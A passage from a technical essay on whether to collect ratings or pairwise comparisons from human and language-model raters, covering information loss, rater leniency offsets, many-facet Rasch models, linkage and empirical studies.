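Radio engineers know the same result from receivers that save power by keeping only the sign of each measurement. Stein, Kürzl and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution*, derive the formula and describe the 2/π loss as moderate for weak signals. *Performance Analysis for Channel Estimation with 1-bit ADC and Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2017) extends the formula to a nonzero threshold, which corresponds to a rater's habit of favoring option A. This habit causes little additional loss. If a rater chooses option A 70% of the time when two items are equally good, the sign still keeps about 58% of the information.

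The loss at large gaps matters less if the developer only wants to know which item is better. At a gap of two standard deviations, a single comparison gives the right order 98% of the time. But it doesn't show whether the gap is two standard deviations or four, because the better item nearly always wins in both cases.

The advantage of ratings is smaller in practice, partly because people usually rate in whole points, and this rounding loses some information. Comparisons also lose less information when raters can declare a tie. If raters do so whenever the difference they perceive is below about 0.6 standard deviations, the three possible outcomes keep about 81% of the information about a small gap.

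### Two raters against one

The 64% figure compares a sign with a numeric difference from the same rater. Regression on raw ratings usually relies on differences between raters, which contain leniency as well as noise. When raters receive items at random, the information that one pair of ratings gives about a small gap is

one rater, sign only: (2/π) / (2 Var(e))

two raters, full difference: 1 / (2 Var(e) + 2 Var(b))

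one rater, full difference: 1 / (2 Var(e))

The sign from one rater is more informative than the difference between two raters when

Var(b) > (π/2 − 1) Var(e) ≈ 0.57 Var(e)

Developers gain more information by removing leniency than they lose by discarding the size of rating differences only if the standard deviation of leniency is more than about three quarters of the standard deviation of the noise. If the two standard deviations are equal, the difference between two raters' scores keeps 50% of the information in the full difference between one rater's scores, and the sign of that one rater's difference keeps 64%.

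For larger gaps, Var(b) has to be larger relative to Var(e) before the sign is more accurate than the ratings. The threshold is 1.3 Var(e) when the gap is one standard deviation of the noise in one rater's difference, and 6.6 Var(e) when the gap is two standard deviations.

*SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model that isolates sounds in a recording, gives a rough idea of how much real raters vary in leniency. When raters scored two models' outputs side by side, the confidence intervals for the difference were up to 20% narrower than when they rated each output separately. A 20% narrower interval means 36% less variance. If different raters supplied the separate ratings, and canceling leniency explains the whole improvement, then Var(b) was about 0.56 Var(e), almost exactly at the crossover. If seeing the outputs together also helped raters notice differences, leniency varied less than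 that, and raw ratings would have worked better than signs.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve with ratings and with pairwise comparisons. When judgments are spread evenly over the items, the error depends in the same way on the number of items and judgments for both kinds of data. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy each judgment is and how far apart the items are, not on the amount of data. The paper's bounds are too loose to show where one kind becomes better than the other.

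The formulas above also weaken the usual argument for comparisons. The full difference between one rater's scores is the best of the three options whenever Var(b) is above zero, so leniency alone is no reason to discard the numbers. Differences in how raters use the scale are a better reason for discarding them.

### Ratings on unknown scales

Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores contain useful information beyond their order, even when each rater distorts the scale arbitrarily. Their simplest case has two items and two raters, with a coin toss deciding who rates which item. Each rater turns quality into a score by an unknown rule that always gives a better item a higher score. Each person rates only one item, so neither rater ranks the two. A method that uses only rankings therefore has to guess which item is better, and it is right half the time.

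Choosing the item with the higher score isn't always better than guessing. Suppose qualities lie between 0 and 1, a neutral rater reports them exactly, and a lenient rater adds 1. The lenient rater's item always has the higher score, so this method is also right half the time.

Wang and Shah show that no fixed method can beat guessing in every case. Choosing the higher score fails in the example above. Any other method must sometimes choose the lower-scored item, and an adversary can then pick two raters who use the same rule and two items that receive exactly those scores. The better item then has the higher score, so the method is wrong for at least one of the two coin outcomes and right at most half the time.

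The solution is to choose at random, but to favor the higher score more strongly when the scores are further apart. If the gap between the scores is g, one version chooses the item with the higher score with probability

½ (1 + g / (1 + g))

The probability is one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Suppose the better item has a quality of 0.8 and the worse one 0.3, and the raters are the neutral and lenient ones from before.

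| Who rates the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rater | 0.8 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Lenient rater | 1.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

Each row is equally likely, so the method is right about 57% of the time, even though it has no information about who is lenient.

It works because the scores are further apart when the higher one is correct. Let u be the better quality and v the worse one, and let h₁ and h₂ be the two raters' rules. The better item's lead is h₁(u) − h₂(v) if the first rater gets it, and h₂(u) − h₁(v) otherwise. The two leads add up to

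[h₁(u) − h₁(v)] + [h₂(u) − h₂(v)]

Both brackets are positive, because both rules give the better item a higher score. So if the better item trails under one assignment, it leads by a larger margin under the other. In the example, it trails by 0.5 under one assignment and leads by 1.5 under the other.

The argument resembles the information theorist Thomas Cover's solution to a puzzle about two envelopes. Each envelope contains a different number, and you open one at random and guess whether it holds the larger number. Cover suggested drawing a random threshold and guessing "larger" if the number you see is above it. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, you are always right. Otherwise you are right half the time, so your overall chance is better than even.

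Here the two numbers are the possible values of the neutral rater's score minus the lenient rater's, which are −0.5 if the neutral rater has the better item and −1.5 if not. The coin toss reveals one of them. The formula above is equivalent to drawing a threshold that falls between them about 13% of the time, so the method is again right about 57% of the time, which is 50% plus half of 13%.

Wang and Shah extend the result in three ways. With two items, the method still beats guessing when the scores contain random noise of any distribution. With many raters, it beats guessing if the developer pairs up the raters, applies the method to each pair and takes a majority vote. With more than two items, it can improve a ranking. Suppose one rater puts A above B and another puts A above C. The rankings don't show whether B is better than C, but the method can use the raters' scores for B and C to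 order them correctly with a better than even chance. If every true order is equally likely and raters receive random pairs, a method built this way recovers the complete order more often than any method that uses only rankings.

### What the theorem can support

The proof shows that ratings contain useful information beyond their order, but ordinary regression isn't guaranteed to extract it. Wang and Shah also show that comparing the items' average scores may be no better than guessing, however many raters there are. One rater can be so lenient that whichever item they rate has the higher average. A scorer trained with squared error predicts averages, so it has the same weakness.

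The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. If the lenient rater adds 10 points instead of 1, the better item trails by 9.5 or leads by 10.5. The method assigns almost the same confidence to its choice in both cases, and it is right only 50.2% of the time. Adding 100 points reduces the advantage over guessing to about 0.002 percentage points.

The randomized method also makes avoidable errors when raters are well calibrated. If two neutral raters score the items 0.8 and 0.3, choosing the higher score is always right, but the randomized method is right only two thirds of the time. In a simulation with random qualities, Wang and Shah found that the method made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters were neutral, and 9% fewer when one of them added a point.

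The method requires random assignment. If the lenient rater always received the worse item, only the first row of the table would occur, and the method would be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same uneven assignment reversed the ranking of three answers under regression.

The theorem also assumes that a rater's scores agree with the rater's own ranking of the items. Wang and Shah say this may fail in quick online tasks, and that they have in mind work such as peer review, where people spend more time on each judgment. Whole-number scales weaken the guarantee further, since ties can reduce the advantage to zero. The result strongly supports the view that scores contain information beyond the ranking, but it gives a developer little reason to expect a large improvement.

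### Whether comparing is scoring twice

The case for ratings so far depends on the assumption that a rater compares two answers by privately scoring each and choosing the one with the higher score. If so, anyone with the scores can work out the comparison. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then implies that the comparison contains no information that the scores lack.

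People may not compare things that way. A rater who sees two answers side by side can look for differences without deciding how good each answer is. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the inequality therefore doesn't apply to human judgments. Their experiments mostly found fewer errors in direct comparisons than in comparisons derived from scores.

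The earlier calculation showed that, for a small gap, a direct comparison keeps 64% of the information in a numeric difference with the same noise. The two are therefore equally informative when the comparison's noise has 64% of the variance, or about 80% of the standard deviation. So if seeing two answers together reduces the standard deviation of a rater's noise by more than a fifth, a comparison is more informative than the difference between that rater's separate ratings, even if leniency is the only distortion. Ratings have a greater advantage when the gap is large.

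Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether direct comparisons differ from comparisons derived from scores. They used data from six online tasks, such as guessing ages from photographs and judging advertising taglines, that randomly assigned each worker to give either scores or comparisons. The 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived ones differed in distribution (p = 0.003). The test treats all the judgments as independent, although each worker supplied several, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value suggests. The test also doesn't show which kind of comparison is closer to the truth.

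Raters can also notice differences that their scores don't show, as with many of the equally rated answers in HelpSteer2. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which includes legal work, about three quarters of the comparisons between scores on individual criteria were ties. When the scores differed, the better text more often had the higher score.

But the information that direct comparison adds isn't always about quality. When the same benchmark's raters compared two texts directly, they preferred the better one more often than chance, but it was also often the longer one. The researchers then rewrote the weaker texts to reverse which one was longer, and had returning raters judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, because a careful legal answer often needs more words.

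Asking people to rate outputs side by side keeps the numerical ratings and lets people compare, but it takes longer. Raters in *SAM Audio* took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a comparison alone. Side-by-side rating also makes the absolute scores less reliable. Raters gave an output lower scores when they heard it next to a better one, so *SAM Audio* emphasizes differences and win rates over average scores.

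## The case for modelling the rater

A developer can keep the ratings, with their level and the size of their gaps, and deal with leniency by estimating it. The simplest way is to add one unknown number per rater, an offset, to the regression. When rater r gives item x the rating y, the loss becomes

loss = (f(x) + b_r − y)²

Training adjusts the scorer f and the offsets b_r together. The developer then discards the offsets and scores new items with f alone. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher's analysis of crop trials, and remarks that panels of assessors rarely seem to use it.

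In the example with answers A, B and C, the strict rater gave B a 2 and C a 3, and the lenient rater gave A a 4 and B a 5. Their ratings of B are 3 points apart, so their offsets must differ by 3. If we make the offsets average zero, they are −1.5 and +1.5. Subtracting them leaves 2.5 for A, 3.5 for B (whichever rater we use) and 4.5 for C. These scores are correctly spaced 1 point apart, whereas regression without offsets ranked the answers backwards. All three scores are half a point too high because the raters' true leniencies, −1 and +2, average half a point. A score from this kind of model is the rating that the average rater in the data would give.

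### Offsets and pairs give the same scorer

Under squared error, estimating a rater's leniency and canceling it are the same method. For a rater with n ratings, let r_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the scorer's error on the i-th item before any offset. For any scorer f, the best offset for this rater is the average error r̄, which leaves a loss equal to the sum of (r_i − r̄)².

This equals the squared error on all the gaps between the rater's ratings, with each pair weighted by 1/n. It is the same identity used earlier to weight the pairs, and it follows from expanding the squares. Each r_i² appears in n − 1 pairs and each pair contributes −2 r_i r_j, so the total over all pairs is n times the sum above. The two losses are equal for every scorer, so the same scorer minimises both, whether it is a straight line or a neural network.

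Economists use a close relative of this result for data that follow the same people or places over several periods. Ishimaru (2021), in *What Do We Get from Two-Way Fixed Effects Regressions?*, proves that a regression with a free constant for each unit gives the same coefficients as one regression on all the differences between observations of the same unit, and credits an earlier version to Han and Lee. In that proof every unit has the same number of observations, so the weight 1/n is the same for every unit and drops out. The weight matters for raters, because they usually judge different numbers of items.

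A developer who is worried only about constant leniency therefore doesn't need the logistic loss, and can stay with regression and add the offsets.

With either offsets or pairs, a rating from someone who judged only one item also has no effect on the scorer. The rating forms no pairs, and in the regression the rater's offset fits it perfectly.

### Subtracting each rater's average

A common shortcut, which halved the gaps between A, B and C in the earlier example, is to subtract each rater's average from the ratings and then run an ordinary regression. A free offset absorbs only the rater's average error, y − f(x), whereas the shortcut removes the whole average rating. To get the same answer as the offsets, the developer would have to center the scorer's outputs too:

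loss = ((y_i − ȳ) − (f(x_i) − f̄))²

where ȳ and f̄ are averages over the items that this rater judged.

The shortcut has long been popular in finance, where researchers subtract an industry's average from each company's result. Gormley and Matsa show in *Common errors* that the resulting estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they can stay wrong however much data there is, while a regression with a free constant for each group is consistent. MacKay and colleagues object to assessment panels using the same shortcut. At worst, it reverses a ranking. If Anna judges answers with qualities of 4 and 5, and Ben judges answers with qualities of 1 and 2, subtracting each rater's average puts Ben's better answer above Anna's worse one.

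Standardising also divides by the rater's standard deviation, a well-known practice in machine translation. This evens out differences in how raters use the scale. Anna gave two answers a 5 and a 4, Clara gave them a 5 and a 1, and after standardising both raters have the values +1 and −1. But any two unequal ratings become +1 and −1, so a pair of ratings shows only which answer the rater preferred. With more items, some information about the size of the gaps survives, but if a rater saw ten nearly identical answers, standardising stretches the small, mostly random differences between their ratings to the same spread as those of someone who saw the best and the worst answers.

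### Pulling the offsets towards zero

When a rater has judged only a few items, a free offset fits a good deal of noise. Partial pooling reduces this by assuming that offsets come from a common distribution centered on zero, and by pulling each estimate towards zero to a degree that depends on how much data supports it. If the qualities of the items were known, the estimate would be

b_r = [n Var(b) / (n Var(b) + Var(e))] × (the rater's average error)

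If leniency and noise have equal variance, the factor in brackets is 0.5 for a rater with one rating, 0.8 for four and 0.98 for fifty. The factor would be 1 if we used the free offset and 0 if we ignored leniency.

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference formerly called NIPS, has used a model to correct reviewers' scores since at least 2002. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes a version that uses normal distributions for paper quality, reviewer offset and the remaining difference of opinion. Each reviewer scored only about four papers, too few to estimate each offset well by itself, so the organisers pooled the roughly 6,000 reviews to estimate four numbers, an overall mean and three variances. They also drew 1,000 sets of plausible paper scores from the fitted model and calculated each paper's probability of acceptance from how often it made the cut. The people making the acceptance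 decisions saw the corrected scores next to the originals.

Pooling distorts the scores when assignment is uneven, because it assumes that a rater's leniency is unrelated to the quality of the items they received. Answers A, B and C break that assumption because the lenient rater got the worse ones. If we pool the two offsets and treat noise and leniency as equally variable, the estimated difference between the raters is 1.5 points instead of 3. The scores for A, B and C become 3.25, 3.5 and 3.75, which is the right order but with only a quarter of the true gaps. If we had assumed that the variance of the noise was more than twice that of leniency, the ranking would have stayed backwards. With many ratings per rater, pooling barely changes the offsets, so this problem becomes negligible.

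### The many-facet Rasch model

An offset in rating points can't be quite right near the ends of the scale, because even a very generous rater can't give an excellent answer a 6 out of 5. Educational testers usually handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, an extension of Rasch's model of test results. It works with the odds of one rating category against the category just below:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

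- θ is the quality of the answer.
- δ is the difficulty of the question put to the rater. Psychometricians call these questions "items", and it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on coherence, for example.
- ρ is the rater's severity, so a lenient rater has a negative ρ.
- τ_k is a threshold, which states how hard it is to get from category k − 1 to category k.

All four are in log-odds units, or logits. Suppose the categories are poor, fair, good and excellent, with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 between them. An answer with θ = 1.5 is judged on a criterion with δ = 0.5 by an average rater with ρ = 0. Subtracting δ from θ gives 1, and subtracting each threshold from that gives log-odds of 2, 1 and 0 for the three steps. If poor has a weight of 1, fair has a weight of e², and good and excellent each have a weight of e³. The weights add up to about 48.6, so the chance of "excellent" is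 20.1 / 48.6, or 41%.

| Rater | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 0) | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 3.2 |
| Severe (ρ = 1) | 13% | 37% | 37% | 13% | 2.5 |

One logit of severity lowers this answer's rating by 0.7 points. It lowers the rating of an outstanding answer with θ = 3.5 by only 0.2 points, from 3.9 to 3.7, because even a severe rater is still likely to give that answer a high mark. So a severity that is constant in logits shifts ratings by different amounts along the scale, which a plain offset can't reproduce.

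With two categories, this is the model of approval and disapproval that led to the Bradley–Terry model earlier. A developer can also give each rater their own thresholds. The model can then tell a severe rater from a cautious one, who avoids the extremes and so has widely spaced thresholds. To train a scorer this way, the developer replaces θ with f(x) and minimises the negative log-probability of the observed ratings.

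### Linkage

No rater model can separate leniency from quality unless shared answers link the raters. Suppose Anna gives answers A and B a 4 and a 3, and Ben gives answers C and D a 3 and a 2. Anna may be a point more lenient, or her answers may be a point better. Both explanations fit the ratings perfectly, as does any mixture of them. If Ben also gives B a 2, then, apart from noise, Anna is one point more lenient, C is as good as A, and D is as good as B.

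We can check a whole dataset by drawing a line from each rater to every item that the rater judged. MacKay and colleagues prove that, once we fix the average offset, the offsets and qualities have a unique solution exactly when this graph is connected. If the graph falls into several pieces, each piece has its own free constant. *Judging Plans and Facets* lists sufficient linkage as the only requirement for deciding who judges what. *Subset detection = Yes*, a page in the manual for the Rasch-model software Winsteps, notes that raw scores avoid the ambiguity by treating all raters as equally severe, which substitutes an assumption for the missing data. Comparisons don't resolve the ambiguity, because nobody compared A with C, and a Bradley–Terry scorer that treats each answer separately can shift the scores of all Ben's answers by the same amount without changing its loss.

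Even in a connected graph, estimates of rater leniency can be imprecise. If two raters share m items, the estimated difference in their leniency has a variance of 2 Var(e)/m. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the standard error of that difference is about 1 point with one shared item and 0.2 points with 25. When two raters are linked through a chain of other raters, the errors accumulate with each link. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends having most or all raters score a common set of responses, preferably a large one that covers the full range of scores.

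With good linkage and many ratings per rater, offsets can help a great deal. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors and 3,000 items scored out of 100, with leniency varying as much between assessors as quality did between items. With two assessors per item, simple averages were wrong by about 10 points on average. Reducing this error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with simple averages, but only two or three with Fisher's method. The conditions were very favorable, however, because each assessor judged at least 400 items, differences in leniency were large, and the simulated scores followed the additive model that the method assumes, apart from a cut-off at 0 and 100.

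Shared items are sometimes unnecessary, because a scorer predicts quality from features that many items have in common. Suppose Anna and Ben never judge the same answer, but both judge short and long answers, and both add half a point for every extra hundred words. The scorer can learn the effect of length from differences within each rater's set and use it to place all the answers on one scale. The offsets then account for any remaining gap between Anna's ratings and Ben's.

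This doesn't work for a feature that never varies within a rater's set. If Anna judges only an older chatbot's answers and Ben judges only a newer one's, the identity of the chatbot cancels from every within-rater difference, as leniency does. A better chatbot and a more lenient rater produce the same data, so what the scorer learns about the chatbot will depend on its starting point and regularisation. Shared features are also an unreliable substitute when the raters' ranges overlap little or not at all. If Anna's answers stop at 200 words and Ben's start at 800, the common scale depends on a guess about how length affects ratings between those points.

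### OpenAI's summarisation ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI published with its research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings of summaries of news articles, using 7-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, most of them language models. The 19 also include the human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

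The model identified three consistently lenient raters and three who tended to be severe, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking. T5 was the best language model on raw averages, followed by a model trained on the reference summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback came first, ahead of even the human-written summaries, and T5 came next. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

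Leniency can't easily explain this reordering, because most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. A lenient rater therefore raises the averages of all 19 systems equally, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Some of the reordering also appeared in a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, where the larger human-feedback model already overtook the one trained on reference summaries.

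The change more likely came from fitting the model to each system separately, which they did because a joint version with a term for the system was "not estimable". Each fit has its own zero, and nothing in the ratings guarantees that the 19 zeros coincide. The units may also differ, because each fit estimates its own thresholds, and many raters gave so many 7s that there was little data for estimating the lower thresholds. A single rater's estimated severity varied noticeably from system to system, which could mean that raters really treat systems differently or that the scales differ.

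Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that distances between points can be compared across two separately fitted scales, but the points themselves can't be compared until someone adds a linking constant. To compare a scale based on human raters with one based on language models, they shifted one so that the same question had the same difficulty on both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no such step for their 19 scales.

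Each fit also had few links between raters. At least two people rated 371 of the summaries, or about 20 per system, and connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 links. A joint analysis could have added links through different systems' summaries of the same article, but separate analyses could not.

Without the system term, the researchers might have been able to estimate all the summaries' qualities in one joint fit, with one severity per rater, and then average the qualities by system. Every summary comes from a single system, so a model with both a quality for each summary and a term for its system partly counts the same thing twice. The researchers describe their results as a proof of concept, and their diagnosis of individual raters is more convincing than their new ranking.

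### Language models as raters

The model gives clearer results when a well-established scale already exists. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. They had nine language models answer the same questions about 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human raters. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, so the fit had to estimate only the thresholds and each language model's severity. This put all nine severities on the same scale.

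| Language model | Severity in logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 |

A higher rating here means a more hateful comment, so a less severe rater tends to rate comments as more hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. Llama and GPT-5.4 are 1.09 logits apart, so Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring categories are about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, capability correlated with severity at 0.52, so the more capable models tended to rate comments as less hateful.

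However, a single severity score per model leaves out a lot. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing a higher category fell by nearly half. Asking the questions one at a time moved MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. Severity also depended on the question and on which group the comment was about. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. A per-rater offset can't remove this kind of bias, and within-rater pairs can remove it only if both comments are about the same group.

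Language models can also differ greatly in severity while correlating about equally well with human marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models marked the same 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks spanned 219 points, yet their correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who pooled ratings from several of these models without offsets would add large differences in severity to the data, and checking each model's correlation with the human marks wouldn't reveal them.

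### When the correction does harm

John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* quotes this remark as evidence against simple corrections. Langford's explanation was that the quality of the papers a reviewer receives varies much more than reviewers' habits do, and that each reviewer reads too few papers for this to average out.

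A short calculation supports that explanation for centering. Suppose each reviewer gets n papers at random. A raw score misses a paper's quality by b + e. After centering, leniency is gone, but the score now also misses by the average quality of the reviewer's other papers. Centering reduces the mean squared error only if

Var(b) > (Var(s) − Var(e)) / n

If quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise 0.5 and leniency 0.3, centering each reviewer's scores makes them less accurate unless the reviewer has read at least nine papers.

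Langford's remark gives no figures and describes the methods only as obvious, so it counts against centering more than against partial pooling. If the assumed distributions are right, partial pooling can't do worse on average than ignoring leniency, because it makes almost no correction when the data don't justify one. NIPS kept using such a model with about four papers per reviewer. But *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* doesn't compare the corrected scores with any independent measure of quality, so the model's use there doesn't show that it improved decisions. In many online tests each person rates only one item, and then even pooling can distinguish a generous rater from a good item only by using the average of other people's ratings of that item.

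Wang and Shah also object to the form of the correction. They argue that people distort scales in ways too complicated for an offset, or an offset and a stretch, to describe, and their proof that scores can beat rankings assumes neither. The essay study partly supports them. On two of four sets of English essays, the language models graded good essays more severely than weak ones. On the third set there was no such pattern, and on the fourth it was reversed.

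A more flexible correction can be less accurate, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* fitted three corrections to 100 human-marked Brazilian essays and compared them on held-out essays. The models' typical error was 191 points with no correction and 160 after subtracting an offset. Rescaling the scores as well brought it to 154, a difference too small to be sure of. A curve that matched the whole distribution of marks overfitted and gave 178. Most of the error remained after all three corrections because it came from disagreements about particular essays, not from how the models used the scale.

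Severity can also change over time. The standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that each rater's severity is constant and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Its model allows a rating to depend on the quality of the previous item the rater judged, and a rater's ability to tell good from bad to improve or decline during the work. This adds several unknowns per rater, so the model needs far more data from each.

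When the rater is a language model, an update can suddenly change how severely it marks. The essay study compared five pairs of model versions and found a shift in severity in all five. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, which would look like a sharp fall in writing standards on a school's records. Four of the five shifts could be detected reliably by having both versions mark the same 20 essays, and the smallest shift needed about 100 essays.

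For human raters, a developer can estimate a separate offset for each session. Under squared error, the equivalence with pairs makes this the same as comparing only items that a rater judged in the same session. Shorter sessions track a rater's drift more closely, but they leave fewer ratings for estimating each offset, and each session needs its own links to the rest of the data.

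## Whether people compare more consistently than they score

Comparisons cancel a rater's leniency, but this helps less if they are noisier than the ratings they replace. Supporters of comparisons usually expect them to be less noisy, but experiments that collected both kinds of judgment only partly support this. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing language model applications, repeats the common view that raters often agree more when they compare because choosing is simpler than scoring.

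### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In 2014 Shah and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to make comparisons. In one task, some workers estimated the distance in miles between American cities, while others said which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, counting a tie as half an error. Both answers came from the same worker, so a constant habit of guessing high canceled out, and the experiment compared only the remaining errors.

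The team published the results twice, with different figures. Each cell below lists the figure for workers who compared, then the figure for workers who gave numbers. The taglines and search results had no true answers, so their "error" is the share of judgments that disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error, 2014 version | Error, 2015 version | Median seconds, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
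| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |

The 46% error for city distances, close to the 50% expected from guessing, was the most striking evidence for comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah et al., 2015) gives 20% instead. Comparisons still have fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, but by more than four percentage points on only two. With about 50 workers in each group, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

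Workers who compared items also took 44% to 73% as long as those who scored them. But each comparison covers two items, so if each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared gave half as many answers. That would explain most of the time saved.

We can roughly convert the error rates into noise levels by assuming that the noise is normal and that every pair in a task has the same gap. In the 2015 figures, direct comparison reduced the standard deviation of the noise by 39% for circles, 34% for piano notes, 20% for spelling mistakes, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. The break-even reduction calculated earlier is about 20% for similar items and higher for items that are far apart, as many of the circles probably were. So even where people made fewer mistakes by comparing, the numbers they gave may have contained more information than their comparisons.

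### A rule based on two noise levels

The worst-case bounds that Shah and colleagues proved, mentioned earlier, also give a decision rule. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a rating and σ that of the noise in a comparison, and suppose that n judgments are spread evenly over d items. For ratings, the lowest worst-case squared error per item is

σ_c² d/n

and for comparisons it lies between

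b₁ σ² d/n and b₂ σ² d/n

where b₁ and b₂ depend only on σ and the range of qualities. The factor d/n cancels, which leaves the rule

compare if b₂ σ² < σ_c²

rate if b₁ σ² > σ_c²

These limits are far apart. With the constants that Shah and colleagues gave in 2014, b₂ is at least 80 and b₁ is at most 0.0002. Comparisons are therefore guaranteed to do better only if the standard deviation of the noise in ratings is at least nine times that in comparisons, and ratings are guaranteed to do better only if the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons is at least 70 times that in ratings. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* improves the lower bounds, which widens the range in which ratings are guaranteed to do better.

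For many judgments of items that are close in quality, the 2/π loss gives a more useful boundary. Each comparison involves two items, so if it reported the full difference, the error per item would be σ² d/(2n). Keeping only the sign multiplies that by π/2. Comparisons are therefore better if

σ² < (4/π) σ_c² ≈ 1.27 σ_c²

When raters receive items at random, their leniency adds to σ_c but not to σ. If comparisons and ratings take different amounts of time, each side should also be multiplied by the time one judgment takes.

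Shah and colleagues checked their rule by estimating the true values from the answers of five random workers at a time. The results fit the theory loosely. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of data were about equally noisy, ratings had a slightly smaller squared error, 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons had a smaller error for piano notes, 0.444 against 0.508, and a much smaller one for distances, 0.168 against 0.330.

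The result for distances is doubtful, however. The order estimated from the ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.085 with the true order, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That matches the error rate in the 2014 version but is hard to reconcile with the revised figure of 20% for single workers, because averaging five workers' ratings should reduce the error unless a few wild guesses dominated the averages. The estimates are the same in both versions, so they may still reflect whatever produced the original 46%.

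Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both comparisons and scores on a few questions with known answers before choosing between the two formats. The quality of a chatbot's answers has no known correct value, so researchers usually measure how well raters agree instead.

### Rating and comparing translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both kinds of judgment and used them to train a translation system. They selected two machine translations of each of 400 German sentences from TED talks, choosing pairs of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the two translations in each pair or said they had no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to test whether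 the students were consistent.

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Raw ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Raters' consistency with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People who compared translations seemed more consistent with themselves than people who rated them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), and individuals varied widely in both groups. Those who compared also found their task slightly easier (5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8). But they agreed with one another no more than the people who gave ratings did. Comparing may bring out settled personal tastes, which make each rater more consistent without making raters agree more. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that raters have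 more to disagree about when judging pairs, especially when both translations have similar flaws.

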